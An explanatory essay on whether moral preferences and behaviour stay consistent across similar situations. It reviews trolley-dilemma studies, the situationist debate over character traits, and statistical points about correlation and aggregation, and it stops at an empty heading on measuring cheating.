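# Do moral preferences carry over between similar situations? Evidence from people and language models

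## What does it mean for a moral preference to carry over?

A moral preference is a disposition to favour one option over another on moral grounds, shown in what people choose and what they judge to be right. Someone who would divert a runaway train to save five lives at the cost of one shows a preference in that case. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how well that preference predicts whether the same person would throw one passenger out of an overloaded lifeboat to save five others. Researchers now ask the same about language models, the programs that generate chatbots' replies. Anyone who infers a person's values from a few answers, or a model's values from a set of test questions, has to assume that preferences carry over to some degree.

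Much of the evidence comes from sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. Two of these dilemmas recur throughout the literature.

### The switch and footbridge cases

In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can flip a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track, next to a large man, and can save the five only by pushing him off so that his body stops the trolley. The philosopher Philippa Foot began the discussion of such cases in a 1967 paper on abortion, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later added the footbridge case.

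Most people find the push harder to accept. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 website visitors. In the average country, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case. In a loop case, where the side track leads back towards the five and the trolley stops only because it hits the one person, 72% endorsed it. The three cases came in the same order in every country, although the level of acceptance varied a good deal.

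The outcomes cannot explain the gap, because in both cases five people die if the bystander does nothing and one dies if the bystander acts (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025, *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*). Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, tested two differences that could explain it. One is whether the harm is a means to the rescue, as on the footbridge, or a foreseen side effect, as at the switch. The other is whether the agent uses personal force, meaning that the force on the victim comes directly from the agent's muscles. Pushing someone with a pole involves personal force, but shooting someone or dropping them through a trapdoor does not.

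Across four versions of the footbridge case, pushing the victim with a pole instead of by hand made no significant difference to how acceptable people found the act, and neither did moving the bystander away from the victim. People found the act more acceptable when a trapdoor replaced the push. A further experiment varied personal force and intention separately, and only a deliberate push, which combined the two, was rated clearly lower than the other cases. In 19 recoded dilemmas from earlier research, intention also mattered without personal force, though less. On a seven-point scale, people rated harm as a means 0.67 points lower than harm as a side effect when no personal force was involved, and 1.61 points lower when it was.

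### Similar in what respect?

The trolley, the rails and the bridge are surface features, details that can change without changing the moral question. The number of people saved, whether harm is used as a means and whether personal force is used are abstract features. Very different cases can share these features, which may affect what is right.

Greene and colleagues tested whether an abstract feature, personal force, would have the same effect in a new problem as in the footbridge problem. Five swimmers are drowning, and a speedboat can reach them only if the driver gets rid of a passenger who cannot swim. People rated the act at 2.28 out of 7 when the driver pushed the passenger out by hand, 2.33 when the driver used an oar, and 3.3 when the driver accelerated so that the passenger fell off the back. Ratings again depended on personal force but not on touch.

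Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*, repeated the comparison with 27,502 people in 45 countries, giving each of them a trolley dilemma and a speedboat dilemma with the same structure. Personal force lowered the ratings in both dilemmas and in all three cultural groups (Western, Southern and Eastern). The extra effect of combining force with intention was smaller in the speedboat dilemma in every group, and outside the Western group the evidence for it in that dilemma was inconclusive. This may partly reflect a shortage of data, since the main analysis left out about 81% of the participants, many of them because they already knew the trolley problem. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, moved the structure of a trolley problem into a more familiar setting and found that an earlier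 result about how the agent's role affects people's judgments reversed. Calling a detail "surface" is therefore a prediction about people's judgments that can turn out to be wrong.

Any two cases are alike in some respects and different in others, so whether they count as similar depends on how they are described. The switch and footbridge cases are the same if the description is "five lives against one", but they differ if it includes whether someone is killed as a means. The loop case resembles the footbridge case in that the victim's body stops the trolley, and the switch case in that nobody has to push anyone.

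A participant's mental description of a situation may also differ from the experimenter's. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which people read a sentence about a basketball and then confirmed that basketballs float. They were quicker after reading that someone had used the ball when a boat sank than after reading that the ball was well worn, because only the first sentence made floating relevant. McHugh and colleagues think moral judgment depends on context in the same way.

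Even the abstract labels can be disputed. Greene and colleagues concede that a bystander on the footbridge might be said to intend only that the man's body stop the trolley, with his death as a foreseen side effect. Under that description, the footbridge case no longer involves harm as a means.

To claim that a preference carries over between cases, we have to state which morally relevant features they share. Suppose someone would flip a switch to divert a trolley from five people to one, but would not push a person in front of it to save five. These choices are inconsistent if only the number of deaths matters, but not if it also matters whether someone is used as a means. The old philosophical principle that like cases should be judged alike also depends on specifying these features.

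### Four kinds of consistency

Researchers in this field use "consistent" to mean at least four different things, and readers can easily mistake evidence of one kind of consistency for evidence of another.

Temporal stability means giving the same answer to the same case at different times. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, treat it as a minimum, because if lasting values govern people's judgments, people should at least give the same answer when they see the same case again. People may change an answer because they have learned something or thought harder in the meantime, so a change is a problem only when there is no reason for it.

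Cross-situational consistency is the degree to which people who score high on a moral measure in one situation also score high in another. It depends on how people rank relative to one another, so researchers can't measure it from one person's answers alone.

A carryover effect is a change in someone's judgment of one case caused by having judged another case first. Suppose someone refuses to push the man off the bridge and then, to stay consistent, refuses to flip the switch, although they would have flipped it if that case had come first. The first refusal caused the second, so the matching answers are not evidence that a preference carries over, despite the similar name. Researchers can detect a carryover effect by varying the order of the cases and comparing people who judged the switch case first with people who judged it after the footbridge case.

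Applying a principle correctly means judging each case as the principle requires. Stable judgments can still be incorrect. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that when two judgments of the same act in the same circumstances are incompatible, at least one must be wrong, but both can be wrong even if they match. Correct application can also produce different answers in similar cases. For example, someone who correctly applies the rule that one may never use a person as a means can flip a switch to divert a trolley, but must refuse to push someone in front of it.

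It is hard to tell from a person's answer whether they applied a principle correctly, because the answer does not show which principle they had in mind. Quinlan and Cohen imagine a group in which half pull the lever and half do nothing. The usual explanation is that half the group reasoned from consequences and half from a rule against killing. The same split could also occur if everyone answered at random, or if everyone followed the same principle and made a mistake half the time.

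### Averages and rank order

A group's average answer can change without changing the order of the people within it, and vice versa. In this invented example, four people rate the sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable), first in the switch case and then in the footbridge case. The last two columns show two possible sets of footbridge ratings.

| | Switch | Footbridge, outcome A | Footbridge, outcome B |
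|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Tom | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Aisha | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Piotr | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Average | 6.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Correlation with switch | | 1 | 0 |

In outcome A, each person's willingness to sacrifice drops by three points. This is a mean-level shift, a change in a group's average response when the situation changes. The order of the four people stays the same, with Maria still the most willing and Piotr the least. Anyone who knows the switch ratings and the size of the drop can work out every footbridge rating exactly.

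In outcome B the average stays the same, but the ranking of people changes. Piotr, who was the least willing at the switch, is the second most willing in the other case, and knowing a person's switch rating doesn't help predict their other rating. A reader who saw only the averages would conclude that the change of case made no difference.

Yes-or-no answers can obscure this even more. If any rating above 5 counts as approval, then in outcome A three of the four people approve at the switch and none approve on the footbridge, so three people change their answers but keep their rank. In outcome B three people approve in each case, but Aisha approves only at the switch and Piotr only on the footbridge.

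The published percentages for real groups also don't show how many people answer both cases the same way. If 81 people in 100 accept the switch and 51 accept the footbridge, anywhere from 32 to 51 could accept both, and anywhere from 30 to 68 could answer the two cases differently. Awad and colleagues found a regular order of acceptance across cases in 42 countries, but this does not show that the people most willing to flip the switch are also the most willing to push. The experiments by Greene and colleagues could not have shown this either, since each participant judged only one case, though they are good evidence about which features change the average judgment.

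### What a correlation says about one person

Researchers usually express cross-situational consistency as a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when people who score high on one measure tend to score low on the other. The correlation depends on each person's distance from the group's average, so subtracting three points from everybody's rating, as in outcome A, doesn't change it.

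Most people find it hard to tell what a correlation means for an individual. *What Correlations Mean for Individual People* (Mõttus, 2022) divides people into a low, a middle and a high third on each measure and counts how often the thirds match. The table applies this method to someone in the top third for willingness to sacrifice at the switch. The figures for a correlation of 0.2 are midway between Mõttus's figures for 0.15 and 0.25. The last column gives the chance that two people picked at random keep their order from one case to the other. For bell-shaped scores with a correlation of *r*, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

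| Correlation | Top third again | Middle third | Bottom third | Two people keep their order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 33% | 26% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 31% | 14% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 25% | 3% | 80% |

Suppose we guess that someone in the top third on one measure will also be in the top third on the other. If the correlation is 0.2, this guess is wrong more often than right, and only a little better than a random guess. Correlations of about this size, from 0.15 to 0.25, are the most common in psychological research. At 0.5 the guess is right slightly more than half the time. At 0.8 it is right nearly three times in four, and people rarely move to the opposite third. People in the middle third are harder to predict. They stay there only 34% of the time at 0.2, and 50% of the time even at 0.8.

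A weak correlation also does little to narrow the margin of error around a predicted score. Compared with guessing the group's average for everyone, a correlation of 0.2 narrows the margin by 2%, one of 0.5 by 13% and one of 0.8 by 40%. A weak correlation can still be useful when dealing with very large groups, as Mõttus says of public health, but it is little help in predicting what one person would do on the footbridge.

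### Judging, choosing and acting

Studies of moral preference also differ in what they ask people to do. Greene and colleagues asked people to judge someone else's act, in this case whether it was morally acceptable for a man called Joe to push the workman. Other researchers ask "What would you do?", which calls for a hypothetical choice. A few put participants in a situation where they have to act. A person might sincerely judge the push acceptable, predict that they couldn't do it, and then act differently from their prediction on a real bridge. A finding about judgments, hypothetical choices or actions may therefore not hold for the other two.

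Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, had people decide whether to press a button that would give one mouse an electric shock or let five other mice receive it. The shock was fake, but the participants did not know this. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas about human deaths did not predict what they did. Colman (2019), in a commentary on the study, notes that 84% of those who faced the real decision pressed the button, while only 66% of those who imagined it said that they would. This 18-point gap is a difference between the averages of two groups. The failure of prediction concerns differences between individuals, and it could have occurred without any gap. That failure is also weaker evidence against carry-over than it may seem, because the hypothetical dilemmas and the mouse decision differed in the victims and the harm, as well as in whether the choice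 was real.

*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later experiment, used a real dilemma about painful but medically safe shocks to people, and participants' answers to traditional hypothetical dilemmas did moderately predict their behaviour. Each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to spread the harm fairly among the possible victims. By the second round, someone had already received a shock. For a participant who cared about fair shares, this made it a different case, in which the same principle called for the opposite choice. Scoring the second round as a repeat of the same case would count that switch as instability.

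## Does moral behaviour in one situation predict behaviour in a very different one?

Psychologists were studying whether children who behave honestly in one setting also behave honestly in others decades before anyone wrote about trolley problems. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May reported the largest of these studies in *Studies in the Nature of Character*, published in three volumes between 1928 and 1930. They observed what children did when they had a chance to cheat, so their evidence concerns actions rather than judgments or hypothetical choices. Both sides of the later dispute about moral character rely on this evidence.

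### Honesty among schoolchildren

Hartshorne and May used 33 behavioural tests of honesty, altruism and self-control with 10,865 children aged 8 to 16 from 23 American communities, as Croom recounts in *Aristotelian Moral Psychology and the Situationist Challenge* (2015). The tests took place in classrooms, at home, in games and at athletic contests. In one classroom test, the researchers collected the children's papers, secretly copied them, and returned them with an answer key so the children could mark their own work. They then compared the papers with the copies to see who had changed an answer.

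The average correlation between any two tests was about 0.20, which is weak. If half the children cheat on each of two tests, this correlation means that a child who was honest on the first has a 60% chance of being honest on the second, compared with 40% for a child who cheated on the first. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty depends mostly on the situation, and that children do not carry a general trait of honesty from the classroom to the sports field.

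However, a single test is a poor measure of a child's honesty. A child who knows all the answers has no reason to cheat, and one sitting next to the teacher may not dare. Circumstances like these lower the correlation between tests even if some children are more honest than others. In *Generality of Honesty Reconsidered* (1963), Roger Burton reanalysed the data without the least reliable tests. The remaining tests had a common component, which Burton took as evidence of a modest general tendency towards honesty. He still agreed with Hartshorne and May that children cannot be sorted into the honest and the dishonest.

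In a smaller 1969 study, Nelson, Grinder and Mutterer exposed 106 sixth graders, aged about 11 or 12, to six temptations each. They attributed about 15 to 26% of the variance, a measure of how much the scores differ, to lasting differences between the children. Only part of the rest came from differences between the six temptations. Some came from individual children finding particular temptations hard to resist, and some from chance.

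Hartshorne and May's correlation of 0.20 fits these percentages if a lasting tendency is all that two acts have in common. That tendency then accounts for 20% of the variance in each act, which is near the middle of the range that Nelson and colleagues found. Readers often square the correlation and conclude that character explains only 4% of behaviour, but 4% is the share of the variance in one act that a single other act can predict.

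Croom objects to drawing conclusions about everyone from a study of children. Behaviour becomes more consistent with age, and Aristotle, whose account of virtue is the main target of the philosophical argument, thought that people acquire virtues through long training. This is a fair objection to applying the figure of 0.20 to adults, but it doesn't provide a figure for them. Thielmann and colleagues have since measured the consistency of cheating among adults.

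### The argument against broad traits

Walter Mischel extended the doubts about honesty to personality in general in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). Psychologists who attribute behaviour to broad traits expect people to behave very consistently across situations. Mischel reviewed studies of honesty, aggression, dependency and other characteristics, and found that behaviour in one situation seldom correlated above about 0.30 with behaviour in another, or with answers to a personality questionnaire. He concluded that broad traits do little to help predict what someone will do in a particular situation. People may still seem consistent to their friends and colleagues, who usually see them in the same few settings.

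About thirty years later, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris turned this research against theories of ethics based on virtue. Their argument has four steps:

1. Virtues such as compassion and honesty are broad traits.
2. If most people had such traits, they would behave consistently across situations that differ widely but all call for the trait.
3. Systematic observation finds that most people do not behave this consistently.
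4. Most people therefore do not have these virtues, or the corresponding vices.

In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, Doris (1998) bases the first step on Aristotle's description of good character as "firm and unchangeable" and on similar statements by modern philosophers. A virtue in this sense is robust, meaning that a person who has it acts well even in situations that make it hard to do so. On this view, if we know that Jim is courageous, we can expect him to do his duty on a sinking ship even if we have never seen him on one.

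Doris states the second step more precisely in *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Lack of Character*. Someone with a trait need not show it on every occasion, but must show it with a probability "markedly above chance" when the situation calls for it. Doris calls a situation diagnostic when it makes the behaviour difficult enough that the person's disposition explains it better than the situation does. A party where almost everyone is talkative is not diagnostic, because a guest's talkativeness there gives us little reason to infer an outgoing personality.

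A correlation cannot settle whether people meet this standard, because it compares people with one another. If everyone in a town returned lost wallets 95% of the time, they would meet Doris's standard for honesty, at least with wallets. But the correlation between their behaviour with one wallet and the next could be near zero, because what a person did with the first might predict what they did with the second no better than anyone else's behaviour would. Doris acknowledges that everyone in a population could have the same trait. Hartshorne and May's correlation of 0.20 is therefore evidence that children differ little in a general tendency to be honest. To say whether the children were honest, we need to know how often they cheated.

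Harman and Doris do not claim that virtue is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) notes that Doris allows for a few virtuous and a few vicious people. He also accepts that behaviour can be stable over time, which he explains by "local" traits, narrow dispositions tied to particular circumstances. A person might reliably help a stranger pick up papers when in a good mood and reliably walk past otherwise. Doris expects most people's characters to consist of many such dispositions, some good and some bad.

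Harman at one point went further than Doris, writing that "there is no empirical basis for the existence of character traits". Doris's weaker conclusion is the one that deserves testing. It allows for lasting moral differences between people, as long as the differences are too narrow or weak to count as virtues.

### What the situationist experiments measured

For the third step, Harman and Doris drew mainly on experiments about helping and harming, in which a small change in circumstances greatly changed how many people behaved well.

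John Darley and Daniel Batson sent students at Princeton Theological Seminary to another building to give a talk, as Croom (2014) describes in *Vindicating virtue*. Half the talks were supposed to be about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured man. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in an alley, coughing and groaning. Among students told that they had a few minutes to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those told that the assistant was ready for them and 10% of those told that they were already late.

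Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of public telephones in shopping malls for some callers and not for others. When the caller left, a woman working with them dropped a folder of papers nearby. Of the 16 callers who found a dime, 14 helped her, compared with one of the 25 who did not. Doris imagines Jeff, a greedy property dealer, and Nina, who takes in stray cats. These figures suggest that if Jeff finds a dime and Nina doesn't, he will probably help and she probably won't.

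In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but the participants believed they were real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in one version, 80% continued to at least 270 volts, where the victim was screaming and demanding to be let out, and 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts. In another version, two authority figures gave contradictory orders when the shocks reached 150 volts, and participants stopped at once or after one more shock.

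All three experiments compared group averages, and no participant appeared in two conditions, so the results don't show whether the people who behaved better than others in one condition would also do so in another. Perhaps each seminary student would help until the pressure not to became too great, and being late was enough pressure for most of them. The student who stopped to help even when late might then be the one most likely to help in any situation. But the results would look the same if that student had merely happened to notice the man's face.

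The experiments also leave much of the behaviour unexplained. Some people in Milgram's experiment refused to continue, although they faced the same victim and heard the same instructions as those who obeyed. Differences between situations cannot explain why people in the same situation behaved differently. A lasting disposition might explain it, but so might a person's mood that morning, and observing each person only once cannot distinguish the two.

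To compare these effects with the correlations between acts, we can express them as correlations too. In Darley and Batson's study, help was offered by 5 of the 8 students in the least hurry, 10 of the 22 in the middle group and 1 of the 10 in the greatest hurry. If we treat the three levels of hurry as equal steps, hurry and helping correlate at −0.37, so someone who knew only how rushed each student was would still make many mistakes in predicting who helped. David Funder and Daniel Ozer made a similar comparison in 1983 and found that several famous situational effects were equivalent to correlations of about 0.4. In Isen and Levin's study, the correlation between finding a dime and helping is far higher, at 0.85. Predicting that callers would help only if they found a dime would have been right for 38 of the 41.

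The dime effect, however, is the least trustworthy of the three. Blevins and Murphy (1974) and Weyant and Clark (1977) repeated the experiment and found no effect of the dime on helping. Other studies support a link between mood and helping, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so the general idea may be right even if the original figures don't replicate. Milgram's result has replicated better. Jerry Burger repeated a version of the experiment, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and reported in 2009 that 70% of participants were willing to continue at that point, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. Darley and Batson's finding rests on groups so small that one more helper among the late students would have doubled their rate of helping from 10% to 20%.

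In another experiment that Harman and Doris discuss, participants heard a crash and a woman's screams from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with only 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. Philpot and colleagues later studied 219 security-camera recordings of public conflicts in three countries, and found that at least one bystander intervened in 91% of them. This seems consistent with the experiment, because an average of 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened.

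Some critics dispute whether failing to help shows a lack of compassion. A seminary student who hurried past the man also had an obligation not to keep someone waiting. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver argue that people in several of the experiments were confused and afraid of embarrassing themselves. If so, fear of embarrassment might be a lasting disposition, though not a virtuous one, that holds a person back in many situations.

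Philosophers have also argued about which experiments count as evidence. Gopal Sreenivasan claimed that Doris had not provided suitable evidence for his conclusion. Webber (2006), in *Character, consistency, and classification*, replied that the experiment Sreenivasan focused on was not one Doris used and had a different structure. Hartshorne and May observed the same children in several situations, so their correlations bear more directly on the third step than the experiments do.

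### What averaging can and cannot do

In 1979 the psychologist Seymour Epstein argued in reply to Mischel that a single act is a poor sample of a person's behaviour, just as one question is a poor test of someone's arithmetic. He asked students to record their feelings and behaviour every day for about a month, then compared the averages for odd-numbered days with those for even-numbered days. The correlations rose as he included more days. This method, called aggregation, averages many acts so that the accidents of single occasions cancel out.

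A short calculation shows how far aggregation can go. Suppose that we give every act a score with a variance of 1, and that any two acts by the same person correlate at *r*. The sum of *k* acts then has a variance of *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*, because each act contributes 1 and each ordered pair of different acts contributes *r*. The sums of two separate sets of *k* acts have a covariance, a measure of how far they vary together, of *k*²*r*. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the two sums, which is also the correlation between the two averages:

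*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. With *r* = 0.2 and ten acts in each set, it gives 2/2.8, or about 0.71.

Predicting one new act is harder, because the new act brings its own accidents, and no amount of information about past acts can cancel these out. The correlation between the average of *k* acts and one new act is

*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

When *r* is 0.2, the correlation is about 0.38 for ten acts and approaches 0.45, the square root of *r*, as *k* grows.

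| Number of acts averaged | Correlation with another average of as many acts | Correlation with one new act | Chance that two people keep their order on the new act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 58% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Limit as acts increase | 1.00 | 0.45 | 65% |

The last column assumes bell-shaped scores, so it is only a rough guide to acts that people either do or don't do. Suppose we have watched two people on ten occasions each and know which was more honest overall. There is a 62% chance that this person will also be the more honest one on the next occasion. Watching them on hundreds more occasions would raise the chance to no more than 65%. After only the first ten occasions, there is about a 75% chance that the same person will be more honest on average over the next ten.

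Hartshorne and May combined tests too. Croom reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.60 for groups of five tests, and 0.61 for altruism. But in the passage he quotes, Hartshorne and May describe 0.61 as the correlation between children's total scores on the helping tests and their reputations for helpfulness, so classmates and teachers had noticed real differences in how helpful the children were. Croom also reports an average correlation of 0.23 between single altruism tests, from which the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of 0.60 between two groups of five.

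How well an average predicts other behaviour also depends on which acts go into it. In a hypothetical case, 20% of the variance in honest behaviour comes from a general tendency to be honest, 30% from how honest the person is in that kind of situation, and 50% from chance. Two acts then correlate at 0.5 if they occur in the same kind of situation and at 0.2 if they don't. A child's average honesty across ten exams correlates at 0.91 with their average across ten more exams, but at only 0.36 with their average across ten acts on the sports field. If all twenty acts come from different kinds of situation, the two averages correlate at 0.71.

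Someone who averaged children's honesty only across exams could therefore find high consistency and still know little about how honest the children are elsewhere. Doris can accept a correlation of 0.91 between exams as evidence of a local trait, meaning one specific to that kind of situation. Epstein's reply to the situationists works fully only if the acts being averaged come from varied situations, and an experiment that follows people through an ordinary month does not guarantee that variety.

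### Traits as distributions of behaviour

William Fleeson proposed in 2001 that a trait is a distribution of behaviour. In this account, compassionate people and cold people both act compassionately at some times and coldly at others, but compassionate people act more compassionately on average. Fleeson asked people to report their behaviour several times a day and found that each person varied a great deal from one report to the next, but their averages were very stable. Both findings follow from the calculation above, so Fleeson could accept most of Mischel's evidence and still speak of traits.

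Meindl, Jayawickreme, Furr and Fleeson later applied this approach to moral behaviour in a nine-day study of college students, described in the handbook chapter *Moral Character* (2025). The students' reports of how honest, compassionate and fair they were being at one moment correlated at 0.35 to 0.74 with their reports later the same day. Their average reports over one half of the study correlated at 0.66 to 0.97 with their averages over the other half.

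These correlations are much higher than Hartshorne and May's, but the students were describing their own behaviour. Someone who thinks of themselves as fair may report being fair at every prompt, whatever they have just done. Bollich's *Self- and Other-Knowledge of Everyday Moral Behaviors* compared people's descriptions of their own moral behaviour, and descriptions by people close to them, with sound recordings of their daily lives. The two sets of descriptions agreed moderately well with each other, but neither matched the recorded behaviour well. This also weakens another argument in the handbook chapter, which infers consistent character from acquaintances' similar ratings of a person's morality, because the acquaintances may share a mistaken impression.

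### Listening to everyday behaviour

The recordings can avoid this problem. In *Eavesdropping on Character*, Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2015) asked 186 adults to carry a small device that recorded for 30 or 50 seconds every 9 to 18 minutes over one or two weekends. Doris is the philosopher who had argued that people typically lack character. The participants included women with arthritis or breast cancer, partners of the women with breast cancer, and healthy adults in a meditation trial. Assistants listened to 19,063 recordings with speech and noted 14 kinds of behaviour, such as apologising, offering help, showing gratitude, criticising and bragging.

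People differed widely. On average they criticised someone in 4.6% of their recordings, but one woman did so in 22.2% and ten people never did. Two groups carried the device on two weekends, and the researchers correlated how often each person showed each behaviour on the first weekend with how often they showed it on the second. Across the 14 behaviours, the correlations averaged 0.47 for 11 women after four weeks and 0.52 for 73 adults after ten weeks. For habits of speech with no moral content, such as the use of prepositions and numbers, the correlations averaged 0.26 and 0.45, so moral behaviour was at least as stable as these habits.

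Correlations for individual behaviours varied widely around the average. In the larger group, the correlation between the two weekends was 0.84 for apologising and 0.78 for complaining, but only 0.05 for gratitude and 0.01 for bragging. A person who often thanked others on one weekend was hardly more likely than anyone else to do so ten weeks later.

The assistants' ratings may also have inflated some of the high correlations. Offering help or support correlated at 0.83 across weekends in this group, although the assistants often disagreed about what counted as help. Their combined ratings had a reliability of only 0.27, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and ratings this unreliable should not correlate so strongly. But the same assistants rated each participant on both weekends, so an assistant who was quick to hear an offer of help would have raised the same people's scores twice. The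 overall result does not depend on such unreliable ratings, because the six behaviours with a reliability of at least 0.70 still have an average correlation of 0.49 across weekends.

Both analyses in the study used averages, although the handbook chapter cites the results as evidence of consistency in single acts too. Even the analysis that compared odd-numbered with even-numbered recordings averaged each set for each person. Participants in the larger group had about 137 usable recordings each, or roughly 68 per weekend. If averages of 68 recordings correlate at 0.52, the Spearman-Brown formula implies a correlation of about 0.02 between single recordings. Comparing single recordings is a much harsher test of consistency than comparing single tests from Hartshorne and May, because a recording lasts less than a minute and usually contains none of the behaviour in question. Still, the calculation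 shows how much a correlation of 0.52 can depend on averaging.

Bollich and colleagues state that their study does not directly test consistency across different situations, although the claim in a press release carried by Newswise was that people stay true to their moral colours "regardless of extenuating circumstances". A man who complains every weekend may be spending every weekend with the same difficult relatives. His complaining would then be stable because his circumstances are, although he may have helped choose them. To tell whether the stability comes from the person or the situation, researchers would have to record the situations as well as the behaviour.

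### What each side can claim

Trait researchers can claim that people show lasting differences in moral behaviour. The 106 sixth graders differed from one another across six temptations, and the recordings, which did not rely on self-reports, showed differences that persisted for weeks. This evidence contradicts Harman's statement that traits have no empirical basis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, very few psychologists would now accept the situationist movement's claims from the 1960s and 1970s.

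Doris's narrower claim holds up better. We value a reputation for courage because we expect it to predict what Jim will do on the sinking ship, which is a single act in an unfamiliar situation. If single acts correlate with each other at 0.2, even a complete record of Jim's behaviour in other situations would correlate with this act at no more than 0.45. An employer choosing the more honest of two applicants for a job with many varied temptations can expect to do better, because the employer cares about average behaviour across those temptations.

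Defenders of Aristotle have replies that do not depend on these numbers. Many of them say that virtue is rare, as Aristotle thought, so finding that most people lack it is no objection to his ethics. This protects the theory as an ideal but gives up on predicting ordinary people's behaviour from their virtues. Rachana Kamtekar, in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004), argues that the experiments tested for the wrong kind of trait. On her account, they looked for isolated habits of behaving in stereotyped ways, but a virtue involves a person's reasoning, goals and values as a whole, so behaviour that looks inconsistent to an observer may make sense to the person who did it.

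Kamtekar's argument also applies to Hartshorne and May's tests. A boy might think it wrong to take money but see no harm in adding a few points to a practice test. The researchers would score him as honest on one test and dishonest on the other, even if he followed his own standard both times. The average correlation of 0.20 includes many pairs of tests that children may have seen as unrelated. Pairs they saw as posing the same question could have correlated more strongly.

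## Is behaviour more consistent when the situations share a structure?

Walter Mischel's 1968 review did much to discredit broad traits, but he still thought that people have stable personalities and that psychologists had looked for the stability in the wrong place. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) proposed that each person has a stable set of "if this situation, then that behaviour" patterns. One child might lash out when other children tease him but take an adult's reprimand quietly, while another might do the opposite. The two could be equally aggressive on average, yet which of them was more aggressive would depend on the situation.

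Earlier researchers had usually defined situations by surface features like place or activity, such as the school playground or an arithmetic test. Mischel and Shoda define them by abstract psychological features, such as being criticised. If a boy loses his temper on the playground because he is criticised, his behaviour there should also help to predict his behaviour at home and in class. If the playground itself triggers his temper, it helps to predict only what he will do on the playground. The theory also allows for people to notice different features, or to interpret the same feature differently because their expectations, feelings and goals differ.

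### The summer camp

The main evidence comes from a six-week residential summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded how the child behaved in five situations. In one, another child teased or provoked them. In a second, another child approached them in a friendly way. In the other three, an adult praised them, warned them or gave them a "time out" from the group's activity.

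The researchers scored each child's behaviour against the group average for that situation. This removes shifts common to the group, such as all the children becoming more aggressive when teased, and leaves a profile of five scores showing where the child was unusually aggressive or calm. They calculated each profile twice, from separate sets of encounters, and correlated the two. If the profiles were only noise, these correlations would average zero.

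| Behaviour | Average profile stability, all five situations | Average profile stability, three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Physical aggression | not calculated | 0.32 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Prosocial talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The first figure for physical aggression is missing because hardly any child was physically aggressive when praised. The figures of 0.08 and 0.20 in the last column are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

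Profiles of verbal aggression and compliance were moderately stable, even when the researchers compared only the three unpleasant situations. A child who reacted badly to teasing did not necessarily react badly to a warning, and this difference tended to persist. These results are averages over many children, and a single child's profile is much weaker evidence. Two random profiles of five scores often correlate above 0.5 or below −0.5, so the correlation of 0.49 for the child Mischel and Shoda use as an example could easily be chance.

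Profile stability is a kind of temporal stability, because it compares a child's pattern with that child's pattern on other occasions. Children can have stable profiles and still change rank from one situation to another. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, reports that aggression in one type of situation did not strongly predict aggression in a different type. He compares this with a 1929 camp study by Theodore Newcomb, who recorded how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations and found an average correlation of about 0.14. Stable profiles and low correlations can occur together because the more each child's behaviour depends on the type of situation, the more the children's ranking changes between types.

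Doris could accept all of this as evidence of local traits. Mischel and Shoda's claim goes beyond his only if a psychological feature brings out the same behaviour in new settings. They chose situations that arose often in many of the camp's activities, so the profiles were probably not tied to one place. But the profiles combine those activities, so they don't show whether a child who lashed out when teased at dinner also did so when teased during woodwork. The children were also unusual, since the camp was a treatment programme for behaviour problems, particularly aggression.

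A study of 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota suggests why people may believe in broad traits anyway. Observers recorded how conscientious the students were in classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent across these situations than those who considered themselves inconsistent. But their profiles across situations were much more stable, with an average correlation near 0.5, against almost zero for the others. They may have been right that they were predictable, but mistaken a stable profile for consistency across situations.

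### Measuring cheating without detecting lies

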